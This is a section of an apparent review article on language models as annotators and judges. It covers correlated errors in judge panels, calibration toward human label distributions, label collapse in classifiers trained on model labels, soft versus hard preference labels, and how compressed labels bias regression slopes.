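A hundred labels are enough to estimate each pair's distribution fairly well. Nie and colleagues had another 100 people label 200 items from each set and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, between the two groups' label distributions. It was 0.06 for the SNLI pairs and 0.07 for the MNLI pairs. The best of the models they tested, all of which predate current chatbots, had a distance of 0.22 from the human distributions on the SNLI pairs. On the MNLI pairs, no model had a distance below 0.30, which is the result of giving each answer a third of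 the probability.

Some of the variation in human labels is still error. On hidden test pairs with a nearly unanimous answer, annotators gave that answer about 92% of the time, so a few of the 100 labels on any pair are probably mistakes. The instructions also told annotators to pick the best category even when they felt uncertain. A 50/50 split may therefore come from two groups that read the sentences differently, or from 100 people who were each torn between the two labels.

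### Nine judges and the noise in nine votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares the votes of a panel of models with the 100 human labels per item in ChaosNLI. Nine models from seven companies, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each voted once on 1,000 pairs from each part of the dataset. On the MNLI pairs, the average total variation distance between the split of model votes and the split of human labels was 0.19 for the third with the least human disagreement, 0.26 for the middle third and 0.35 for the third with the most.

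However, even nine people would not match the split of 100 exactly, because nine votes are a small sample. If people divide 50/30/20, the votes of nine people drawn at random differ from that split by 0.18 on average. For an 80/20 split, roughly typical of the easiest third, they differ by 0.11. The models' distances are a little under twice as large in both cases. Much of the rise from 0.19 to 0.35 would therefore have occurred with a panel of people too, because small samples differ more from even splits than from lopsided ones.

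The rest of the gap comes from models making the same choices. Kohli counted a vote as an error if it differed from the most common human label, and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated. A formula from survey sampling turns the average correlation, φ, into a number of effective votes for k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0) and as one if they always err together (φ = 1). On the MNLI pairs φ was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. The formula approaches 1/φ as k grows, so no number of similar judges could count as more than about 2.6 votes.

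All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimity was also weak evidence of a correct label, since unanimous panels were wrong on 9% of their pairs. Mixing models from different companies hardly helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most strongly correlated errors, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

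The models' 2.18 effective votes should also be compared with a human baseline. When Kohli drew ten human labels per pair at random, they counted as only 5.8 votes, although the draws were independent. On a disputed pair, many people's labels differ from the most common one, and the formula treats this as correlated error. By the same calculation, nine people would count as about 5.5 votes, so the models have roughly 40% of the effective votes of a human panel their size, not the 24% found by dividing 2.18 by nine.

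Calling many of these votes errors is also harsh, because in 22 of the 51 cases where every model was wrong, no label received even half of the human votes.

### What 32 judges are worth in people

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured the squared error between a panel's split of votes and the human split, instead of scoring the panel against a single correct label. It then calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would have the same expected error. If h(c) is the share of people who chose answer c, one random label has an expected squared error of 1 − Σh(c)², and the split among m labels has 1/m of that error. On the MNLI pairs, one human label has an average error of 0.454. The 32-model panel's error was 0.197, so it matched 0.454 / 0.197, or about 2.3, human labels.

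| | MNLI pairs | SNLI pairs | αNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels that match the 32 judges | 2.3 | 3.75 | 3.4 |
| Estimated limit with unlimited similar judges | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Share of error due to the pooled histogram | 11% | 5% | 0.1% |

The comparison allows for sampling noise, because its human baselines are small samples of labels. The last row splits the error into a part that is the same for every item, the gap between the panel's pooled histogram and the human one, and a part that varies between items. Correcting the pooled histogram with a constant shift would remove at most 11% of the error. On αNLI the panel's pooled histogram is almost identical to the human one, but its 32 judges match the human labels on individual items no better than three or four people would.

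Changing which models were on the panel helped more than adding models. Li and colleagues tried every panel of five or seven models on the three tasks and on a set of toxicity ratings. The panel of the most accurate models was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members with weaker models that made different errors raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and brought the panel closer to the split among human labels. But they chose and scored the panels on the same 1,000 items, and a search over up to 3.4 million combinations will always find some that fit those items by luck. The gains on new items are probably smaller.

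### Wider scores that point the same way

If models fail because they spread their answers too narrowly, we might expect training them on human scores to help. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested whether a wider spread also means better agreement, using ratings of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam instead of sentence pairs. They subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores and treated the result as an arrow with one coordinate per item. The more widely the scores spread, the longer the arrow. For a single criterion, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the size of the correlation between the raters, so 0° means a perfect correlation and 90° means none. Multiplying all of one rater's scores by three makes that rater's arrow longer but doesn't change its direction, so the correlation stays the same.

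Three open-weight models started with 0.32 times the human spread (SD). Fine-tuning on human labels and then on human preferences raised this to 1.08 times. The angle to the human scores, measured over four criteria together, fell only from 87.7° to 87.1°, and the average correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.13, so the SD alone would have made the training look far more successful than it was.

However, this is an unfavourable test for training. The dataset merges the scores of 15 annotators into one reference, so nobody can measure how well another person would have agreed with it. Even the untrained models were barely closer to that reference than shuffled scores were.

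A second dataset covers health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, with three separate raters per answer. On two subjective criteria, models correlated with one another about as well as people did, at about 0.35. Their correlations with people were only 0.21 and 0.24, or 58% and 66% of the human level. On whether an answer met its task's checkable requirements, their correlation with people was 88% of the human level.

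### Training, calibrating and steering a judge

The moral ratings and purchase surveys showed that models have more information about disagreement than a single vote conveys. Three kinds of remedy adjust the probability a model gives each label towards the share of annotators who chose it.

*Training on distributions.* Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, fine-tuned two small open models on SNLI, MNLI, SummEval and MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for giving the most common human label. They added a second objective, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

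KL = sum over labels of (human share) × log(human share / model probability)

This becomes large when a model gives almost no probability to a label that many people chose. Because the human shares often come from only a few raters, each training step also shifts them slightly in the direction that makes the model's task hardest. This is meant to keep the model from fitting chance variation in a small sample.

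Five labels can give a poor estimate of how 100 annotators would label a pair. In *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the original five labels of 341 MNLI pairs had an average total variation distance of 0.295 from the 100 labels. Five labels drawn at random from a 50/30/20 split would differ from it by about 0.25 on average. The distance is larger for these pairs because ChaosNLI included only pairs whose first five labels were split, so some pairs look disputed when they aren't.

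*Calibration* transforms a model's probabilities without changing the model. Temperature scaling, the simplest version, takes the logarithm of each probability, divides it by one fitted number, and converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 100%. With a divisor of 3, probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1% become 67%, 18% and 15%. The ranking of the labels never changes, so the model's top answer stays the same. Dirichlet calibration fits a full linear transformation of the logarithms and can also shift probability towards particular labels. NAPHA, a 2026 method, adjusts the probabilities towards human label shares, taking into account their entropy, or how evenly they are spread.

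*Steering* changes the model's internal state while it processes an item. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) changes the list of numbers that represents the input at one layer of the network. A small trained function uses these numbers and the model's original label scores to compute a correction from a few learned directions, which is added to the list. The remaining layers run unchanged and produce new probabilities. The correction is trained on individual human ratings, and when the ratings have an order, the training penalty takes it into account.

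Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on 14 sets of ratings, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the human labels (the maximum possible is 0.83). The training result comes from their own replication of the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | All 14 sets | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.220 |
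| NAPHA | 0.449 | 0.227 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.214 |
| Steering | 0.352 | 0.198 |
| Training on distributions | 0.338 | – |

On ChaosNLI, temperature scaling gives most of the improvement by fitting a single number, which suggests that the unadjusted model's main fault is overconfidence. Steering reduces the distance slightly further, but the remaining distance of about 0.2 is still three times the distance between two groups of 100 people.

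The averages over all 14 sets are harder to interpret, because some of the gain may come from learning the pooled histogram. For the consistency ratings of SummEval summaries, Dirichlet calibration cut the distance from 0.772 to 0.209, while temperature scaling cut it only to 0.622. As with the example ratings in the prompt, much of that gain could come from learning that the experts nearly always gave a 5. The comparison has no fixed-histogram baseline.

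Steering also raised the average Spearman correlation with the mean human rating from 0.449 to 0.579 on the 11 sets with ordered ratings, which a fixed histogram could not do. On the Indian health ratings, by contrast, training changed little besides the spread. The datasets, languages and training targets all differ, so it is unclear which of them explains the better result.

Steering trains about 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for the fine-tuning. But it requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. It also needs human ratings for each criterion, since corrections learned on one dataset transferred poorly to others.

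Calibration helped less on emotion labels. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, the best of three simple methods reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence by 12% to 14% for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and by about 1% for Qwen3-8B. A much smaller model, RoBERTa, had roughly half the divergence of the uncalibrated language models, but it had been fine-tuned on tens of thousands of comments from the same collection.

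### When one model beats several people

Researchers often have no use for a perfect distribution and want to know only what a group thinks on average. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that a model can then be a better source than a few members of the group. They count the average of k estimates as wrong by:

mean squared error = bias² + γ × V + (1 − γ) × V / k

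The bias is the average error of the estimates, V is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between the errors of two estimates. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. The last two terms sum to V divided by the number of effective votes, so correlated errors limit what averaging can do here too.

As with the moral ratings, one person's opinion is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the group's. Suppose 70% of women would call a comment toxic. If we read one woman's yes or no as an estimate of 100% or 0%, its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging five women's answers reduces the error to 0.042, and averaging six reduces it to 0.035. A model that is always off by 20 percentage points has a squared error of 0.04, so it is slightly more accurate than the average of five women's answers but less accurate than the average of six.

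Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, using the judgments of at least 50 members of each group as the truth. They asked GPT models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. For women, one model answer was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. Single model estimates were also more accurate than those of people who answered the same question about the group. People tended to underestimate the percentage, and some were much worse at judging a group other than their own.

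This seems to conflict with the result for the 32 judges, which were worth only two to four people. On 1,000 toxicity ratings from another source, a 32-model panel was worth only 1.5 people. The datasets and models differ, but so do the questions. Each panel member said whether a comment was toxic, and that vote leaves out whatever the model knows about the people who would disagree. Amin and colleagues asked for the percentage directly. The advantage they found for models therefore supports asking about the group, but not treating a model's vote as one more person's.

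The advantage also shrinks for groups that a model has learned less about. In the DICES safety ratings, the error of the open model GPT-OSS 120B was larger for more specific groups, such as college-educated Black women compared with all college-educated people, and generally larger for rarer groups. People were significantly better than most models at predicting on which comments men and non-binary people would differ. For such groups a model may fall back on stereotypes, much as models in the survey studies gave personas too much weight. Low variance is then misleading, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time and looks reliable.

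Letting a model reason before answering could also make its answers worse. As it reasoned, the model tended to shift from estimating what people would say to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

Giving a model a few human labels can also bring its distribution closer to the crowd's. On the 341 MNLI pairs, the total variation distance from the 100 crowd labels was 0.296 for the labels of four experts and 0.289 for GPT-4o's probabilities. The distance fell to 0.226 when Chen, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the four experts' labels along with explanations that GPT-4o had written for them. Explanations written by people gave almost the same result.

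### Choosing between the centre and the whole distribution

For a yes/no question, the average determines the whole per-item distribution, so the result of Amin and colleagues covers both. On a scale from 1 to 5, different distributions can have the same average. Unordered labels, such as those in sentence inference, have a most common label but no average.

The centre of the human label distribution is enough for ranking summaries, comparing two systems, or giving each essay one fair score. For these tasks, a model need not imitate the spread of human opinion, although its own spread can still be useful. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the probability-weighted average of a judge's scores consistently beat its most probable score. The probability-weighted average also did better for word ratings.

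The per-item distribution matters when a decision depends on the people outside the majority. A moderator may want to know that 30% of readers find a comment threatening, even if most do not. A research team may want to send only disputed items to human experts. For the parachute pair, a model that answers "follows" with full confidence gives the most common label, but its answer doesn't show that half of the people disagreed.

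Checking a single item's label distribution takes far more human labels per item than checking an average over a whole dataset. For the average, one or two labels on each of many items are usually enough, because the errors cancel. If opinion on an item is evenly split, the share estimated from five labels has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and the standard error is still five points with 100 labels.

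## Training classifiers on model labels

The remedies in the last section trained models on human labels. Researchers and companies also have a language model label thousands of texts, then use its labels to train a classifier, a much smaller program that can label millions of texts cheaply. The classifier also learns any tendency in how the language model uses the labels.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

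For each training text, the classifier gives every possible label a probability. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the total penalty, where the penalty for each text is minus the logarithm of the probability given to its training label. For texts that the classifier cannot distinguish, the penalty is smallest when its probabilities match the share of each label among them. If 80% of such texts are labeled "hateful", it learns to give that label a probability of 80%. The classifier then outputs the most probable label.

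*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls errors systematic if they push labels in a consistent direction, and random if they do not. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are hateful, and a classifier trained on the labels can tell the two kinds apart. One labeller mislabels a random fifth of the comments. The classifier learns an 80% probability of a "hateful" label for the hateful comments and 20% for the others, so it classifies every comment correctly. A second labeller never flags a harmless comment but misses 70 of the 100 hateful ones. The classifier then learns a probability of 30% for the hateful comments and classifies them all as "not hateful".

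The first labeller made 200 errors and the second only 70, yet the second one's classifier finds no hate speech. Training on more comments would make the learned 80% and 30% more precise but would not change either figure. If the second labeller catches slurs but misses veiled hostility, its classifier will learn to do the same.

Random errors in labels take more data to average out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test in which random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels for which of two answers was better. The trained models' results still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely.

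### Film reviews, products, manifestos and tweets

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, measured how much a classifier loses when a model replaces the human labellers. They used four collections that people had already labelled:

- IMDB has film reviews, half positive and half negative.
- ECommerce has products in several categories of slightly unequal size.
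- Manifestos has political texts sorted by stance, with fewer examples and unequal classes.
- Toxic has tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, with very unequal classes.

Two small versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, labelled the training texts after seeing three examples. Lu and Smith then trained RoBERTa, a small classifier based on Google's BERT, on either the human or the model labels. They repeated each training run five times and tested every classifier against human labels.

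Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label. F1 rates one label at a time. It combines precision, the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are right, with recall, the share of texts deserving the label that receive it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 90 of 100 comments are harmless and 10 are hateful, a classifier that labels everything harmless has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for "harmless" and 0 for "hateful", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

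The table gives accuracy and then macro-F1 for each set of training labels.

| Training labels | IMDB | ECommerce | Manifestos | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94%, 0.94 | 96%, 0.96 | 84%, 0.79 | 91%, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93%, 0.93 | 66%, 0.67 | 66%, 0.42 | 87%, 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93%, 0.93 | 93%, 0.93 | 72%, 0.61 | 84%, 0.57 |

The model labels did almost no harm on the film reviews. On the tweets, the 3B model's labels lowered accuracy by 4 points but macro-F1 by 0.10, because the classifier got worse mostly on the rare classes. Lu and Smith read the errors and found that both the language model and the classifier trained on its labels did poorly on these classes. The larger model did not reliably help, since its labels for the tweets produced the worst classifier.

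Classifiers trained on model labels also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts:

expected error ≈ distance from human labels to model labels + distance from model labels to what the classifier learned

More data shrinks only the second part. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) found results consistent with this on another task in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, where they trained small models to find names of people, places, chemicals and other things in text. On all four datasets, the small model's F1 was within about 0.03 of the F1 of the language model that labelled its training data. Clean labels would have raised the small model's F1 by 0.09 to 0.17.

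### Five runs, five different classifiers

Training involves chance, so Lu and Smith also checked whether the five runs gave the same answers. On the manifestos, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.84 with human labels, 0.53 with the 3B model's labels and 0.44 with the 7B model's. All five classifiers agreed on 82%, 50% and 30% of the texts, respectively. Two political scientists who each trained a classifier on the same 7B labels could therefore count different passages as left-wing, even if their classifiers had similar accuracy.

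Lu and Smith suggest that small changes in training matter more where the model's labels are far from the human ones, but admit that they have not worked this out rigorously. A simpler possible cause is that similar texts carry two labels in nearly equal numbers, so a small difference between training runs can change the classifier's answer. Random labeling errors would have this effect too, so unstable answers do not show that the labels are systematically biased. Stable answers do not rule out a problem with the labels either, because a classifier that always gives the most common label is perfectly stable.

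Both remedies tried on the 7B labels need human annotators. The first replaced the labels about which the model was most uncertain with human labels. This raised alpha on the manifestos to 0.60 but hardly changed macro-F1, and it can't find errors that the model makes confidently. The second prompted the model several times with different examples and used human labels wherever its answers differed. This raised macro-F1 from 0.61 to 0.78 on the manifestos and from 0.57 to 0.74 on the tweets.

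Lu and Smith write that their remedies recover only 60% to 75% of the loss, but these figures amount to more than 90%. Much of the gain may come from the human labels. On a hard task the model's answers will differ often, and people will have to label much of the training set. The models were also small even for 2024, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of how labels from current models would perform.

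### Label collapse in Bengali comments

Larger models can also miss the rare classes. For *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 58,000 comments, mostly in Bengali, from six social media platforms. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each labelled a quarter of them for topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm, and all four labelled a shared fifth. The models' labels were mostly "other" (52%), "neutral" (65%), "not hateful" (95%) and "not sarcastic" (96%). Pramanik and colleagues call this label collapse.

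To check whether the comments really were so bland, they had people label 500 of them. The table shows how many comments received each label.

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic "other" | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
| Sentiment "neutral" | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Sentiment "negative" | 90 | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
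| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

The bias ratio is the models' average count for a label divided by the human count. It is 1.23 for "neutral" and 0.30 for "hateful". Because the ratio compares pooled counts, it can make the labels look more accurate than they are. On average, the models flagged 14 comments as hateful, but only about nine of them were among the 46 that people had flagged, a miss rate of 80%. The miss rate for sarcasm was 75%.

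Raw agreement among the models did not reveal a problem. All four answered "not sarcastic" for about 96% of the shared comments, but Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, was −0.001, or about chance level. There was no comment that all four models called sarcastic.

Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions, which told both people and models to choose "other", "neutral" and "no" whenever a comment was unclear. The models' prompt also said to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate". But the instructions cannot be the whole cause, because Claude received them too and chose "neutral" far less often than people did.

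They then trained more than 40 classifiers. The next table shows scores for BanglaBERT, a small Bengali model, first against the models' labels and then against the 500 human-labelled comments. The last column gives the score for always answering with the most common human label, which we can work out from the human counts. Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1.

| Task | Against model labels | Against people | Always the most common label |
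|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 75%, 0.71 | 58%, 0.09 | 58%, 0.09 |
| Sentiment | 79%, 0.68 | 63%, 0.26 | 63%, 0.26 |
| Hatefulness | 97%, 0.77 | 93%, 0.48 | 91%, 0.48 |
| Sarcasm | 96%, 0.59 | 94%, 0.48 | 93%, 0.48 |

An accuracy of 93% or 94% looks excellent, but the macro-F1 shows a classifier that found essentially no hateful or sarcastic comments.

Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the classifiers inherited the collapse, but their figures do not quite support this. They say the classifiers in the human test were trained on Claude's labels, but Claude's most common labels on the 500 comments were "national" and "negative", so a classifier that copied Claude would not settle on "other" and "neutral". Something else probably went wrong in that test. The miss rates of 75% and 80% in the labels are better evidence for their conclusion, since a classifier trained on such labels would have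 little chance of learning the rare classes.

### When model labels work

Model labels do not always collapse, and when they don't, having many of them can outweigh their errors. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 labels for about 25,000 comments cost $28, while human labels for 3,800 cost $316. When tested against the majority vote of several people, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had a macro-F1 0.02 to 0.05 higher than those trained on human labels for three of four classifier types, and 0.02 lower for the fourth.

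The human training labels were a weak baseline, since each came from a single crowd worker and such workers agreed with one another only moderately (alpha 0.43 to 0.49). But GPT-5.2 also labeled about the right share of comments hostile, 21.8% against 21.7% for people in the test set. To get this share, the prompt had to ask two questions, whether a comment mentions immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively. With a single question, GPT-5.2 labeled 30.2% hostile, and classifiers trained on 3,800 labels did worse by 0.02 to 0.05. With the full training set, the difference was at most 0.02.

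Although the overall share of comments labelled hostile was correct, GPT-5.2 gave that label to comments about border control more often than people did, by 49 percentage points. The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Among their errors, 11% to 30% had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore catch fewer of these mistakes.

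Another approach gives doubtful labels less weight. Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, start from a small set of human labels and a large set of model labels:

1. Two classifiers each train on half of the human labels. After every pass through the data, the program records the probability that each classifier gives to the language model's label for each text.
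2. The average of these probabilities over the passes is the classifier's confidence in the label, and their SD is its variability.
3. The first classifier's weight for a label is confidence plus variability. The second's is confidence minus variability. With a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.4, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.
4. Both classifiers start again and train on the model labels, each using the other's weights, which the program keeps updating. Labels that both classifiers steadily doubt count for little in either.
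5. Finally they train once more on the human labels, and the program averages their answers.

Training on weighted labels from Phi-3, a Microsoft model, gave an average error rate of 23.3% across five datasets of news, questions and reviews. The rate was 25.0% for Phi-3 itself and 21.1% for classifiers trained on full sets of human labels. On three of the datasets, Phi-3 used its most frequent label twice as often as its least frequent, although the true classes were equally common. On those three, the error rate was 4.3 points higher for two classifiers trained on the same labels without weights.

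Rahman and Caragea also made the true classes unequal in size, with the largest ten times the size of the smallest. The method's error on these three datasets rose from 33.0% to 34.6%, but it was still two percentage points lower than that of a rival method that also uses model labels.

These conditions are easier than those for the Bengali comments. Down-weighting doesn't change labels, so some texts in the rare class must already be labelled correctly. If a model labels 80 of 100 similar hateful comments "not hateful", the classifier will get them right only if the 80 wrong labels weigh, on average, less than a quarter as much as the 20 right ones. If 60 labels are wrong, they must weigh less than two thirds as much as the 40 right ones. The human-labelled texts must also include enough of the rare class for the first classifiers to recognise it. A random sample of 20 Bengali comments would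 include about two hateful ones.

Merdjanovska and colleagues started without human labels. They left out doubtful labels, using separate rules for missed and invented names. This raised F1 by 0.008 to 0.020, a small part of the gap to training on clean labels.

Combining the labels of several models may help, but only if the models err in different directions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews one study in which media bias classifiers trained on the majority vote of three models did about as well as those trained on expert labels. It also cites evidence that some models label too little text as abusive and others too much.

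### Preference labels and overconfident reward models

Companies also train chatbots on preference labels, which say which of two answers is better. A reward model learns from these labels to give any answer a score, and further training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. It turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability that A is preferred:

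P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Solving for the score gap gives r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P)), so every target probability asks for a particular gap.

| Target probability that A is better | Score gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | unlimited |

A soft label is a probability such as 60%, and a hard label is 0% or 100%. If every label for a kind of pair is 100%, a wider gap between the two items' scores always lowers the penalty, so training keeps widening it.

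Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a language model instead of people to judge which of two replies was less harmful. When the model answered directly, its probabilities for the two options were used as soft labels, which worked much better than hard ones. When it reasoned in writing first, it usually stated its choice before the final answer, so nearly all the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Chatbots trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more.

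The narrower limits cap the score gap at 0.41. Almost every label becomes 40% or 60%, so the distribution still has two peaks and the labels still do not show which pairs were close. The researchers judged the improvement by the chatbots' general behaviour and give no figures for it.

Labels clustered near 0 and 1 make a reward model overconfident when the language model that produced them settles close calls the same way each time. Single human votes are also 0 or 1, but if 60% of people prefer A, their votes on many similar pairs average 60%, and so does the reward model's training target. A language model that reasons before answering and picks A every time gives an average target of 100%.

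*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists averaging a judge's repeated verdicts as one way to get soft labels, but this helps only if the verdicts vary. Wang and colleagues found that judges' scores always had a smaller standard deviation when the judges reasoned before scoring.

### Soft and hard labels in 2025 and 2026

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared classifiers trained on majority votes with classifiers trained on soft labels, which give the share of votes for each class. The study used 10,000 photographs, each of which many people had sorted into one of ten classes. Accuracy was 85.7% with majority votes and 86.9% with soft labels. Calibration differed much more, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 7.0 percentage points for majority votes and 1.9 for soft labels.

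Hard labels did as well as soft labels when the program drew a new label for each photograph on every pass, in proportion to the votes. The expected penalty is then the same as with soft labels. With only five votes per photograph, drawn labels did slightly better. But keeping each drawn label for 50 passes made the predictions much worse, probably because the classifier memorised it.

Memorisation may also explain a result in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). Reward models scored the two responses in a pair as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if the training data included every annotator's vote.

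Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the vote shares among the photographs, which kept the overall amount of disagreement but assigned it to the wrong photographs. Accuracy fell to 12%, barely above chance.

Soft labels are not always better. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes training models to check each step of a mathematical solution. The soft label for a step was the share of eight attempts continuing from it that reached the right answer. Once unreliable data was filtered out, hard labels worked much better. A step is either correct or not, but the share of successful attempts also depends on what happens later, which adds noise to the label.

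Adjusting a reward model after training may not make up for information lost earlier. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how well models predicted, on a graded scale, how strongly people preferred one answer to another. A model trained on the grades came within one level for 72.5% of pairs. A reward model trained on soft labels did so for 47.8%, even with cutoffs fitted afterwards.

Soft labels do not remove a one-sided error, but they can make it easier to correct. Suppose that a language model gives hateful comments a 30% probability of being hateful and harmless comments 5%. Its hard labels are all "not hateful", so a classifier trained on them learns to treat the two groups alike. A classifier trained on the probabilities learns to give hateful comments 30% and harmless ones 5%. It still labels every comment "not hateful" at a cutoff of 50%, but a cutoff of 20% would separate the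 groups, and a small set of human labels would be enough to find that cutoff.

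## Estimating shares and relationships from model labels

Researchers also use model labels directly as measurements. A political scientist might have a model label 10,000 speeches, then report what share of them attack immigrants or whether hostile speakers win more votes. How much a distorted label distribution matters depends on whether the researcher is estimating a share or a relationship.

### What compression changes

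Compression can leave rankings and averages intact while it distorts variances, shares above a cutoff and gaps between groups. In the ten-item example, Model A matched the human mean and never reversed the order of two items, but its ratings varied too little and included no 5s. The average rating of items 7 to 10 exceeds that of items 1 to 4 by 3 points in the human ratings but by only 1 point in Model A's. Model A matched the mean only because it compressed the ratings around the human mean. In the purchase surveys, GPT-4o compressed its ratings around a value a full point too low. A constant shift, such as a difference in severity, changes the mean and the share above a cutoff but not the variance or the gaps between groups.

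Compression also changes regression slopes. A slope is the average change in an outcome when a predictor rises by one unit. To see the effect, write each model label as:

model label = a + b × human label + error

The error is the part of the model's label that is uncorrelated with the human label. The slope b equals r × s, where r is the correlation between the two sets of labels and s is the model's SD divided by the human SD.

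Suppose the label is the outcome, such as an essay score that depends on hours of tutoring. Every point that tutoring adds to the human score adds only b points to the model's score, so:

slope with model labels = r × s × slope with human labels

Now suppose the label is the predictor, such as an essay score that predicts later grades. The slope is the covariance of label and outcome divided by the variance of the label. Switching to model labels multiplies the covariance by r × s and the variance by s², so:

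slope with model labels = (r / s) × slope with human labels

Both formulas assume that the error is unrelated to the other variable in the regression. Model A has an r of 0.89 and an s of 0.45, so a slope shrinks to 0.4 times its size when the model's ratings are the outcome and doubles when they are the predictor. The next table gives the factors for a model with a correlation of 0.8.

| Model's SD relative to the human SD | Slope when the label is the outcome | Slope when the label is the predictor |
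|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 0.32 | × 2 |
| 0.8 | × 0.64 | × 1 |
| 1 | × 0.8 | × 0.8 |
| 1.25 | × 1 | × 0.64 |

No spread of the model's labels makes both slopes correct. If the labels are pulled toward the mean just enough to minimise squared error (an SD of 0.8 here), the slope is correct when they are used as a predictor but too small when they are used as an outcome. Quantile mapping, which gives the model's labels the same histogram as the human labels, leaves both slopes too small. Standardised slopes, which measure both variables in SDs, do not depend on s, but they still shrink by a factor of r.

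Compression alone doesn't change whether a slope is statistically significant, because the slope and its standard error change by the same factor. A test for whether an effect exists can therefore be valid even when the estimate of its size is wrong.

### Errors that differ between the groups

The formulas fail when a model makes different errors on the groups being compared. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug study with 10,000 patients in which an annotator reads health records and marks whether each patient had a side effect. The drug's true effect was 1.0 in log-odds.

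| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a random 15% of labels | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the drug, 1% without | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the drug, 30% without | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the true value. Its errors pull the estimate towards zero, as compression does. The other two are almost equally accurate, but labels from one make the drug look much safer than it is, and labels from the other make it look more dangerous.

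When the label is the outcome, its errors must average zero at every combination of the predictors for a slope to be unbiased. Compression violates this condition mildly, because it lowers high ratings and raises low ones. Errors that depend directly on a predictor can even reverse the sign of a slope, as happened to about 15% of the coefficients in the feeling-thermometer study.

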